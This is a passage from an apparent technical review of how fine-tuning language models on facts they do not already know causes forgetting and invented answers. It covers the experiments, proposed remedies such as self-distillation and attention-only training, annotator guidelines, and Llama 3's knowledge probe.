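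Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication at larger sizes in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, also on EntityQuestions. They sampled 210 completions for each fact and sorted the facts into five levels by the share of completions that were correct. Each training run then used 1,920 facts from one level for a single epoch. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% after training on facts it never got right, 57.5% after training on facts it got right 25% to 50% of the time, and 53.9% after training on its best-known facts. The corresponding scores for the 70-billion-parameter version were 40.8%, 54.9% and 51.8%. These averages weight the five levels equally, so they are not comparable with the PaLM 2 scores, but in both studies training on partly known facts gave the best results and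 training on unknown facts gave the worst.

Larger models also lost accuracy in Dang and colleagues' experiments. On the all-unknown type, accuracy fell by 81% of its original value for Qwen 3 8B and by 74% for Qwen 2.5 32B, compared with about 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger models had different training settings, so this does not show that size makes the problem worse. When they used real facts from EntityQuestions with the small model, the drop was 37%, which suggests that the invented biographies exaggerate the effect somewhat.

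*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides a small example involving identifiers in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. A model recalled 43 identifiers correctly before fine-tuning but lost 24 of them during it. It retained facts that were in the training data much better than facts that were not.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short-answer questions and from training sets that contain little else. A typical instruction dataset also includes coding, editing and conversation, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether including such examples reduces the harm. Becker and colleagues cite other studies that found models also hallucinated more in long responses after training on unknown facts.

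### Is early stopping enough?

Early stopping is attractive because it takes little extra work and requires no labels for the training facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' main experiment, it removed nearly all the harm from keeping unknown examples instead of deleting them. But that experiment suited early stopping unusually well, because the development questions were of the same kinds as the test questions and measured factual accuracy directly, and the model took many epochs to learn the unknown facts.

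Mixed instruction data has no such clear stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when a dataset combines many tasks that peak at different times. A developer might choose the version whose responses people or other models prefer, which may not be the one that retains the most facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on Alpaca's general instructions, preference scores peaked at epoch 4, and by the end of training factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak. That figure doesn't show how much accuracy the model had lost by epoch 4.

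The harm can also occur too early in training to avoid. Dang and colleagues found a 52% drop on the all-unknown type after one epoch, about the same as after three or five. After Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on unknown facts for one epoch, it could reproduce only 17% of them, yet it scored 12 points lower than after training on partly known facts. They reported a gap of about 8 points after just 240 examples, or 30 weight updates. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that performance on pre-training facts collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new individuals, when the model had learned very little about them. Mixing in some of the old facts reduced the collapse but did not prevent it.

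Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ye and colleagues compared unknown facts with known ones. Gekhman and colleagues' model also did worse at early stopping when trained on unknown facts (37.5%) than on MaybeKnown facts (43.6%). Ghosal and colleagues tuned early stopping separately for each training set, and training on obscure facts still gave worse results. Stopping early can prevent further damage, but it can't give the model the practice it would have gotten from better examples.

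The order of the training data may matter as much as its length. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the total. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Ending with known facts helped even when none were of the same type as the unknown ones. A developer using this method would still need some facts that the model knows, but would not have to test the whole dataset.

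Early stopping is still worth using, preferably with a development set of varied factual questions that the base model answered correctly. Such a set can show which facts the model has forgotten, but not whether it invents answers to questions it could never answer.

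## Why the harm occurs and how changes to training limit it

Early stopping reduces the damage but does not explain its cause, which affects what a curator should do. If training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, the training responses need to change. If it disturbs facts the model has already stored, a different training method may be enough.

### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why a model forgets facts it knew. More than one could be true.

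*Learned guessing* applies the imitation argument to known facts. In this explanation, the model learns to guess so habitually that it also guesses on questions it could have answered. If this is the cause, unknown facts should do about the same harm regardless of their topic.

*Limited capacity* means a model can store only so much, so new facts push out old ones. If this causes the harm, the harm should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

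*Interference* arises because a model represents similar things in similar ways. Changing the weights to store a fact about one town also changes the model's output for towns with similar representations. Learning new facts should therefore mostly damage the model's recall of old facts about similar subjects, and learning facts about very unusual subjects should do almost no damage.

### Name-like places and random identifiers

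Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B to match invented places to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", but the training was otherwise identical. They then measured how far the model's accuracy on real places it already knew fell from its peak.

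With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy by 39 points. The identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the smaller drop. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the harm depends much more on the subject of a new fact than on its answer.

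Limited capacity can't easily explain this, because a million facts should take up about as much room with either type of name. They also take up very little of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, since choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, and a million such facts come to about 8 million bits.

In a second test, with 10,000 new facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. The similarity column shows how close the names' vectors were to those of real cities in the base model's last layer, before fine-tuning. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

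| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues argue that learned guessing can't easily explain these differences, because the model practised answering unknown questions equally often in every condition. But this only counts against the simplest version of guessing. A model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a town and treat "Loc_fcfb46ee" as a separate case. Training on Bergadena would then make it guess about Milan, training on the identifiers would not, and training on names that look somewhat like towns would have an intermediate effect. The wrong answers might show whether interference or guessing is the cause. Interference should make wrong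 answers about Milan favour the countries taught for the most similar names, while guessing should produce much the same mix of countries for every town.

Facts about invented places are also unusual among unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts partly because, in most real cases, the model has already encountered the subject and lacks only one detail about it.

*MixSD* (2026) proposes another cause of forgetting, which is that target responses written by people or other models have low probability under the trained model, so learning to imitate them forces harmful changes to its weights. This may contribute, but it doesn't obviously explain a gap between names and identifiers, since the correct country should be hard to predict for both.

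### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as a single matrix, W. Each subject x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each possible answer y has a vector u_y. The matrix adds up one product for every stored fact, and the model gives the answer with the highest score:

W = Σₓ u_answer(x) k_xᵀ

score of y for x = u_yᵀ W k_x

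One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds η(u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ to W, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. This also changes the score of Greece for Milan:

change = η u_Greece · (u_Greece − ū) × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The part before the multiplication sign is how hard the step pushes towards Greece, and the part after it is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italy's score for Milan starts 3 above Greece's and stays the same, and that each step pushes with a strength of 0.1. With an overlap of 0.7, each step on a similar town adds 0.07 to Greece's score, so Greece overtakes Italy after 43 steps. With an overlap of 0.05, it would take about 600.

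Real training data pushes towards many countries at once, and the pushes partly cancel out. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting a fact as

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η √(S/d))), with S = M × the average squared overlap

where m is the correct answer's lead, d is the length of the vectors, M is the number of new facts and g is a decreasing function. Facts with a small lead should therefore suffer most, and they did. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary SFT cost 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts and 11 to 12 on HighlyKnown ones.

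The formula works less well for comparing the two experiments. With the similarities in the table, a million identifiers have about 40 times as much total overlap (S) as 10,000 name-like places, yet they caused less forgetting (4 points against 10.3). The similarity measure may explain the mismatch, because even unrelated words often have fairly similar vectors in a language model, and 0.45 could be close to the minimum. The derivation also assumes fixed keys, but the keys of known places moved about twice as far in training on name-like places as in training on identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

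### Updating only the attention layers

If the new facts aren't worth learning, a developer can try to stop the model from storing them. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, updating only some of the weights. Each figure is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after training.

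| Weights updated | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, trained on known facts only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

With attention-only training, the model learned the right answer format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept most of its old ones. Updating only part of each feed-forward layer gave results in between. In one such run, the model learned 24% of the unknown facts and scored 88.3% on the held-out known facts. The harm therefore seems to depend on how many new facts the model learns.

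The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether it is safe to update all the attention weights. According to one appendix, doing so still causes forgetting, and only a single attention matrix should be updated. But the table in another appendix shows 93.1% for updating all the attention weights and 90.1% to 92.7% for updating single matrices.

Researchers also disagree about where the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that as the share of unknown facts rose, the model's attention to the person's name just before it answered fell. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs prevented much of the forgetting, but it lowered accuracy by 3.67% when all the training facts were known. *How do language models learn facts?* instead reports that attention patterns stayed stable while old knowledge collapsed, and that a small network with no attention layers showed the same collapse.

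Kaplan and colleagues' table suggests that the harm starts in the feed-forward layers, since updating only those layers caused all the damage. Changing them also alters the input to later attention layers, so attention to names could fall even if the attention weights never changed. The drop that Dang and colleagues measured may therefore be an intermediate step in the harm rather than its origin.

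### Self-distillation

Unlike freezing weights, self-distillation is useful when a developer wants the model to learn the new facts. The model learns them while a penalty keeps its predictions close to a teacher's. In Kaplan and colleagues' version, the teacher is an earlier copy of the same model. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include methods where the teacher is the current model or the same model with different input.

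Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

loss = next-token loss + λτ² × the average over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL divergence is zero when the probabilities from the teacher and the student (the model in training) match for every possible next token, and it grows as they diverge. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ, which sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, was 0.5.

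Accuracy on held-out known facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, versus 94.6% without the penalty. In the two larger models, self-distillation ended 2 to 3 points below training on known facts alone, while ordinary SFT ended 11 to 12 points below.

Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. When a question asks which country a town is in, the most probable tokens are mostly competing countries. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that preserving the relative probabilities of these tokens stops a new fact from changing the answers for similar towns.

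Penalties on the weights helped much less than self-distillation, which kept 90.8% accuracy on held-out facts. The best alternative was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and kept 83.4%. This fits the associative-memory account, because limiting the size of every change doesn't specifically prevent learning about Bergadena from interfering with what the model knows about Milan.

The drawbacks of self-distillation are that it requires the teacher's predictions for every training token and that its results depend on the choice of teacher. Using the untrained base model as the teacher slowed learning and gave the worst held-out accuracy of any teacher tested.

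Training on mixed data may still be better than removing everything except the best-known facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 15% to 5% or less, while ordinary SFT and self-distillation on the mixed data kept it at 13% to 14%. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar pattern at early stopping, when their model correctly answered 9.0% of WeaklyKnown questions after training on HighlyKnown facts and 14.1% after training on the natural mixture. Filtering too strictly may therefore make facts that the model barely knows even harder to recall.

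### Results on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear only incidentally. They tested it on facts it knew well before this training. The preference score is the share of responses that a judge model preferred to reference responses, counting ties as half.

| Training method | Final accuracy (%) | Change from peak (points) | Change from start (points) | Preference score at epoch 4 (%) |
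|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 79.5 | −7.4 | −2.6 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | −1.7 | +3.1 | 52.3 |
| Attention only | 86.0 | −0.9 | +4.3 | 47.2 |

All three changes from peak are measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any run, which standard SFT reached at epoch 3. Standard SFT lost only 2.6 points from its own starting accuracy. The test had 229 questions, so the gap between standard SFT and self-distillation is about 13 questions. The preference scores come from 200 instructions and vary by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation's lead there means little.

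Under standard SFT, accuracy fell from 86.9% at epoch 3 to 80.3% at epoch 4, so stopping at epoch 4, when preference scores peaked, would not have avoided most of the loss.

Neither remedy used labels of what the model knew, so a developer could apply both without running a test such as SliCK on the training data. Both therefore take much less work than filtering, although the evidence on real instruction data comes from one small model and one dataset.

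### PRISM: penalising confidence in risky facts

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, change the loss only on words that state facts. They split each target response into atomic claims, mark the words that express them and give each sentence a risk score r, from 0 for well supported to 1 for unsupported. A sentence that depends on a riskier one inherits its score. If the model gives a factual token the probability p, PRISM can add

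penalty = r × −log(1 − p)

to the ordinary loss, after averaging over factual tokens and multiplying by 0.1.

The penalty applies only if the token is the model's top prediction and would remain so after losing a share r of its probability. Say a token has a probability of 0.8, its closest rival has 0.1 and r is 0.5. The token would drop to 0.4, and the other tokens' probabilities would triple to keep the total at 1, which puts the rival at 0.3. The token stays on top, so it gets a penalty of 0.8. A rival that started at 0.15 would rise to 0.45 and overtake it, so there would be no penalty.

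PRISM doesn't stop a model from learning an unknown fact. If "Hubbard" has a probability of 0.0001, ordinary training raises it as usual, and the penalty can apply only once "Hubbard" has become the top prediction. Sentences with the maximum risk score never get a penalty, because a token's reduced probability would be zero. In addition, the risk score measures how well supported a claim is, not whether the base model knows it.

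PRISM improved only modestly on ordinary SFT, raising the average over three factual benchmarks by 0.5 points for Qwen 3 4B, 2.8 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the smallest model, two of the three other penalty weights that Xu and colleagues tried did worse than ordinary SFT, so its gain could be noise. Two of the benchmarks give the model retrieved passages to answer from, and the third checks responses against a reference text. None of the three tests whether PRISM helps a model recall facts from its weights, or stops it from inventing them when it has no documents.

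### Does interference explain invention?

Kaplan and colleagues' experiments can't show whether interference causes models to invent answers, because they measure only the loss of known facts. Their formula does suggest how it might contribute. The matrix stores no answer for a village the model has never encountered, but it still gives every country a score, and the highest score will tend to go to the country of places with similar names. Interference could therefore explain which false answer a model gives, but it doesn't explain why the model answers confidently instead of declining, as learned guessing does.

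Models can also start to invent facts during pre-training, before any fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that as soon as models began to learn about individuals at this stage, they made overconfident predictions about people they had not seen, although they were less confident than about people they had seen. Removing unknown facts from instruction data can't undo this overconfidence.

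A curator who mainly wants to stop a model from inventing answers shouldn't rely on attention-only training or self-distillation. Attention-only training could make invention more likely, because a model that can't store the unknown answers can lower its loss on them only by guessing better. Self-distillation keeps the model close to a teacher that was also trained to answer every question. Until someone tests these methods on questions whose answers the model never learned, changing the target responses is the more direct remedy.

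### Does it explain harm on unrelated relations?

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by up to 14 points on relations in the training data and by up to 6 points on relations absent from it. They took the drop on absent relations as support for the idea that the model learns to guess, since where a village is has nothing to do with who founded a company.

The subjects were less separate than the relations, though. Some training questions asked where an organisation was founded or which country a work was created in, and some test questions asked who founded an organisation or who wrote a book. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the overlap depends only on the subjects, so a new fact about one company could disturb other facts about similar companies. But a place name would have to score higher than a person's name to change an answer about a founder,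 which seems unlikely to happen often. Interference probably explains some of this harm, but it is a less natural explanation here than for Milan.

The recovery that Dang and colleagues saw when training ended with known facts of other types is stronger evidence that the harm involves more than lost information. Training on other facts can't restore information the model has lost, so much of what seemed lost must still have been in the weights. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that interference may damage recall without erasing stored information.

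If similarity between subjects causes most of the harm, a curator should first remove unknown facts about ordinary-looking people and places, and can worry less about serial numbers or random codes. The base model's activations give a rough measure of that similarity before training. But if the model is learning a general habit of answering without using what it knows, filtering by similarity will miss some harmful examples. The curator would then need to reduce unknown facts of every kind, or at least end training with facts the model knows.

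## Answers written by human annotators and the guidelines they follow

Many target responses are written by people, whom developers call annotators or labellers. In their published guidelines, developers ask these writers for accurate responses but include almost nothing about what the base model knows.

### Instructions to writers

Three well-known projects have published very different amounts of their instructions to annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors who wrote responses for OpenAI's InstructGPT, but the only instructions it prints are excerpts from those for rating finished outputs. LAION published its full *Guidelines* for Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset from 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, has one paragraph on what Meta asked of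 the people writing responses.

| Subject | InstructGPT (as described in the paper) | Open Assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Below helpfulness in training data, above it in final evaluations | Only information that credible sources have verified | Responses should be truthful |
| Research | No mention | Reviewers should research a reply's accuracy | No mention |
| Citing sources | No mention | Sources must exist, but no rule about citing them | No mention |
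| When to skip | Very unclear tasks | Reviews of replies whose accuracy is uncertain | No mention |
| Uncertainty | Reject a false premise rather than call the matter unclear | Tell the user when information is unverified | No mention |
| What the model knows | No mention | Only that it lacks live information | No mention |

OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when creating training data, while those doing the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truth first in training would probably involve refusals. How often a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model might learn to refuse harmless requests. The training order matters most for facts the model does not know, because a labeller who follows it will answer a hard question as fully as possible, whether or not the model knows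 the answer.

OpenAI's criteria for selecting labellers also had little to do with facts. The company considered how candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and responded to sensitive prompts, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Labellers could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but the paper mentions no similar rule for prompts outside their expertise.

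Two features of the InstructGPT data probably limited the harm. About 27% of the training prompts were closed-domain, meaning the response should use only information in the prompt, as a summary does. The responses were also short, which left less room for facts. Their median length was 18 tokens for prompts that labellers wrote and 39 for prompts from customers.

However, OpenAI trained on these responses for 16 epochs. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first epoch, but people preferred the responses of models trained for longer, and OpenAI chose its final version using a model trained to predict such preferences. Choosing a model this way risks selecting one that is less factually accurate. In Kaplan and colleagues' Alpaca runs, preference scores peaked after factual accuracy had begun to fall.

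LAION's rules on truth are much stricter. Writers should present only verified information, warn the user about anything unverified and avoid "unfounded assumptions". Reviewers should research each reply and skip any whose accuracy they can't determine. LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* repeats the rule about skipping and bars replies generated by ChatGPT and other chatbots. The ban is meant to keep other models' writing out of the dataset, but annotators can still include any fact they can look up.

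The LAION rule that came closest to addressing the model's own knowledge was one against information "inaccessible to the assistant, such as the current weather". It covers facts that no model could have in its weights, but not facts that one model has and another lacks.

LAION also told reviewers to rank a reply that admits ignorance below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. This is a sensible way to judge an assistant's answers, but it favors a correct reply even if that reply is later used to train a model that never learned the fact. A volunteer who looked up Benedict and wrote "Hubbard County" would have followed every rule, and the reply would have ranked above "I don't know".

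Two of LAION's other rules probably increased the number of facts unknown to the model. LAION asked prompt writers to include questions they might put to a search engine or a specialist, and reply writers to rely on credible sources. People answering from memory mostly use well-known facts, but a search engine lets them answer questions about almost any village. Research makes their responses more accurate, but also more likely to contain something a small model doesn't know. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) warn in *FLAME* that even high-quality responses written by people may contain information that is new to the model.

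Using better-qualified annotators doesn't keep facts the model doesn't know out of instruction data. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), from a Polish language-model project, describes a team of more than 50 annotators, all with university degrees, who worked under detailed guidelines. New annotators trained for four weeks, and the senior ones had doctorates. Their task was to write a prompt and "a correct response". A team like this should make fewer mistakes than volunteers, but a specialist's correct response could easily contain more facts that the model has never learned.

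### Published rules and actual practice

A lab may perform checks that its published documents omit. OpenAI revised its labelling instructions throughout the InstructGPT project and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, so labellers received more guidance than the paper includes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its description of how its models should behave, drew partly on documentation the company had already used to collect human feedback. OpenAI intended the draft to guide researchers and data labellers but had not yet used it in that form.

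A lab could also test responses after the writers have finished, and the writers' guidelines would then not need to mention the test. Meta's single paragraph is too short to support a conclusion either way.

There is some evidence that OpenAI did not check the thousands of responses used to train InstructGPT against the model's knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether the model's statements were true rather than whether the model was honest, because honesty depends on what a model believes and "we can't infer its beliefs". Schulman, a co-author, raised the problem publicly a year later.

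Open Assistant is a clearer case, because LAION's guidelines are public and contain no step for checking what a model knows. Such a step would have been hard to add because the dataset was meant for anyone to use, and the volunteers had no single model to check.

### Why a writer cannot do the check alone

People often write responses before the model that will train on them exists. Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, both from 2025, on Open Assistant responses from 2023, so the volunteers could not have queried either model to check what it knew.

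Developers also train models with very different amounts of knowledge on the same responses. Lin and colleagues used Open Assistant to train Llama 2 70B, which has more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen 3 4B. OpenAI used its demonstrations to train InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and the smallest could easily lack a fact that the largest has learned.

In OpenAI's tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse after the full training process than GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger versions improved on GPT-3. The small model may have learned to state facts it didn't know, but this is weak evidence because the training included reinforcement learning and TruthfulQA doesn't focus on obscure facts.

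Even a writer with access to the right base model would learn little from asking it a question once, because SliCK and recall probing both rely on repeated attempts. A writer's sense of which facts are obscure helps somewhat, since models tend to recall popular facts better, but it doesn't account for differences between models, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT.

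It makes more sense for writers to verify that a response is true and for the developer to test afterwards whether each base model knows the facts in it. Writers could help by marking the facts they had to look up. Those are probably the most likely to be unknown to a model, so a developer with a limited budget could test them first. Unlike a label of "known" or "unknown", the mark would remain useful for later models.

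### How much of Open Assistant a small model knows

Becker and colleagues tested 3,467 Open Assistant responses this way. The responses contained 18.5 claims each on average, and about 38% of the claims needed no stored knowledge. Recall probing showed that Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the remaining 11.5 claims per response, so the average response contained about 2.4 claims that the model did not reliably know.

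The unknown claims were more common in some responses than in others. In 302 responses, so little remained once they were removed that GPT-5 mini replaced the whole response with a refusal. For Qwen 3 4B, 61% of the knowledge-dependent claims in those responses were known, compared with 82% in the others. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 60% and 83%.

The overall figure depends heavily on the cut-offs, and it measures whether the model agrees with the writer, not whether the claims are true. If a volunteer made a mistake and Qwen 3 4B answered correctly, its answers would contradict the claim, and the claim would count as unknown. Some of the 8,199 "unknown" claims may be errors of this kind. Removing them is a good idea anyway, but the share of *true* facts that the model lacked was probably a little below a fifth.

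Dropping every response with an unknown claim would be wasteful, because the dataset has nearly four known claims for every unknown one and many responses contain both.

### Training on LFRQA and LIMA

A response in LIMA, a human-written dataset with a reputation for high quality, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" to support a claim about how glial cells migrate in the brain. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a fact that is probably too obscure for a model to have learned in pre-training.

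Almost any reviewer would like a citation in a human-written answer, because it is specific and gives the reader something to check. But a model that doesn't know the cited paper can learn from it only that a scientific claim ends with a surname and a year in brackets, and the easiest way to reproduce that pattern on another topic is to make up a reference. Guidelines that ask writers to cite sources could therefore teach a model to invent them, unless the sources are in the prompt or the model can search for them.

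Wu and colleagues then tested the effect of such data in another version of the paper behind the CCP filter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B for three epochs on 10%, 40%, 70% or all of LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers to questions in seven fields, including biomedicine, finance and technology. For each amount, they also trained on a filtered version. To make it, they removed the quarter of claims least familiar to the model, as measured by CCP, and had another model rewrite what was left.

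Each model then wrote 500 biographies. Truthfulness is the percentage of atomic claims that a fact-checking system confirmed. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each biography with one from a model trained on LIMA and chose the more informative. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well. Each cell gives the score with the original answers first, then the score with the filtered ones.

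| Model | Share of LFRQA | Truthfulness (%) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 56.5 → 59.7 | 22.1 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 53.4 → 65.5 | 15.6 → 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 49.2 → 70.0 | 16.8 → 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 50.2 → 70.5 | 15.6 → 10.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10% | 41.1 → 55.5 | 46.3 → 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 40% | 51.1 → 61.5 | 50.0 → 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 50.6 → 56.9 | 45.3 → 36.9 |
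| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 49.6 → 54.4 | 47.5 → 39.7 |

With the original answers, training on all of LFRQA instead of a tenth lowered Llama's truthfulness from 56.5% to 50.2%. This drop alone doesn't show that unknown facts are to blame, because the larger training set had roughly the same share of them and the model also trained for about ten times as many steps. In the filtered runs, the same increase in data raised truthfulness from 59.7% to 70.5%, so the amount of human-written data can't be the whole problem.

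Filtering improved truthfulness in every comparison, including those on a second test, in which the models described 500 less standard subjects. But filtering also removed a quarter of the claims, and a model that imitates sparser answers may become more truthful only because it makes fewer claims. Ruling this out would require removing a quarter of the claims at random and checking whether truthfulness rose as much.

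Llama became less informative after filtering, by about 6 points on biographies and 8 to 9 on the second test. This probably overstates what users would lose, because some of the lost detail must have been false. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether the biographies were true, so an invented date of birth counted as information.

The results for Qwen are less clear. More of the original data did not make it less truthful, and it did worst with the smallest amount. Filtering sometimes made it *more* informative, particularly on the second test. Wu and colleagues suggest that human-written data harms weaker models more because more of its facts are unfamiliar to them. That is plausible, but comparing these two models can't establish it because they come from different families.

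They also repeated all the runs with LIMA added to LFRQA. This lowered truthfulness for both models on both tests, whatever the amount of LFRQA, and the drop on biographies was 3 to 10 points. Adding LIMA also made Llama's biographies 11 to 14 points more informative, so the trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness is real for Llama. Qwen's biographies generally became less informative.

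These experiments used three epochs, far fewer than the 50 at which Gekhman and colleagues saw the worst damage. They are also closer to ordinary practice than experiments with short questions, because people wrote the answers as full explanations and the models then had to write about subjects outside the training data.

### What human answers add

Human-written responses may contain facts the model lacks, but unlike the model's own responses, they are independent of its mistakes. In the dark-matter example, the target response had the correct figure. A response sampled from Qwen 3 4B would very likely have repeated the model's error, and training on it could have made the error harder to remove.

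Human annotators also mention facts that the model knows but would not have included. Becker and colleagues point out that replacing a human response with one sampled from the model loses all of these facts. Qwen 3 4B knew roughly four-fifths of the knowledge-dependent claims in Open Assistant, so the loss could be large. An annotator who knows the subject can show the model which of its facts belong in a good answer, and the model can learn this without learning any new facts.

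Much of what annotators demonstrate is behavior rather than factual knowledge. LAION asked its writers to request clarification when a prompt was unclear, to give at least two common viewpoints when a user asked for an opinion, and to warn users about the dangers of medical or legal advice. A base model has had little training in any of this. Even methods that replace human responses usually begin by showing the base model several, because it needs examples of what a response should look like.

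For this reason, Lin and colleagues keep the human response for prompts that don't call for facts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Such responses are much safer to train on, but some still depend on stored knowledge. As Becker and colleagues note, a model can write a haiku only if it knows that the form has three lines and a fixed pattern of syllables. A fact-checker would find no claim about this rule in a person's haiku, but a model that doesn't know the rule has to guess it, just as it would guess a county.

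## How labs and open projects source and filter answers from models

In the training recipes that developers have published since 2024, models write most of the target responses, some of which replace the work of human annotators. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) kept about 6,800 prompts from Open Assistant for Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model, but had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new responses. Those responses can include facts that DeepSeek R1 knows but Olmo 3 does not.

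Developers filter model-written responses heavily, but rarely by what the trained model knows. The clearest exception is Meta's recipe for Llama 3.

### Llama 3's knowledge probe

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. It adopted the principle that training after the pre-training stage should align the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and it cited Gekhman and colleagues in support. To apply the principle, Meta created new training examples in six steps:

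1. Take a snippet of text from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the snippet.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

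Suppose a snippet says that Benedict is in Hubbard County. If the sampled answers are Louisiana, Texas and Washington, the target response becomes a refusal. If some of the answers are "Hubbard County", there is no refusal because the errors aren't consistent. An answer such as "a small community in the United States" wouldn't lead to a refusal either, because it is uninformative.

Llama 3 can judge the answers in step 4 even when it couldn't answer the question correctly itself, because it only has to compare an answer with the snippet. Meta didn't need a stronger model or human graders as a result. Because the snippets come from pre-training text, the model has also had at least one chance to learn each fact.

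That guarantee has a drawback. Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models fail to recall many facts they have stored, so some of Meta's refusal examples probably taught Llama 3 to decline questions whose answers were in its weights. Meta also acknowledged that a snippet can be false, and collected a small set of labeled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

Meta leaves out details that a curator would need, including how many answers it sampled and what share had to be wrong. It describes the 405-billion-parameter version by default and doesn't say whether it repeated the probe for the 8B and 70B versions. If it reused the 405B model's results, the 8B model would have had no refusals for facts that only the larger model knew. Meta also doesn't report how much the probe reduced hallucination.

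### Llama 3's other filters

The probe adds examples to the training data but doesn't check the existing responses. For each prompt from its annotators, Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 responses from the latest version of the chat model and kept the one that a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) scored highest. These responses came from an earlier version of the same model, so they probably contained fewer facts the model didn't know than another model's responses would have.

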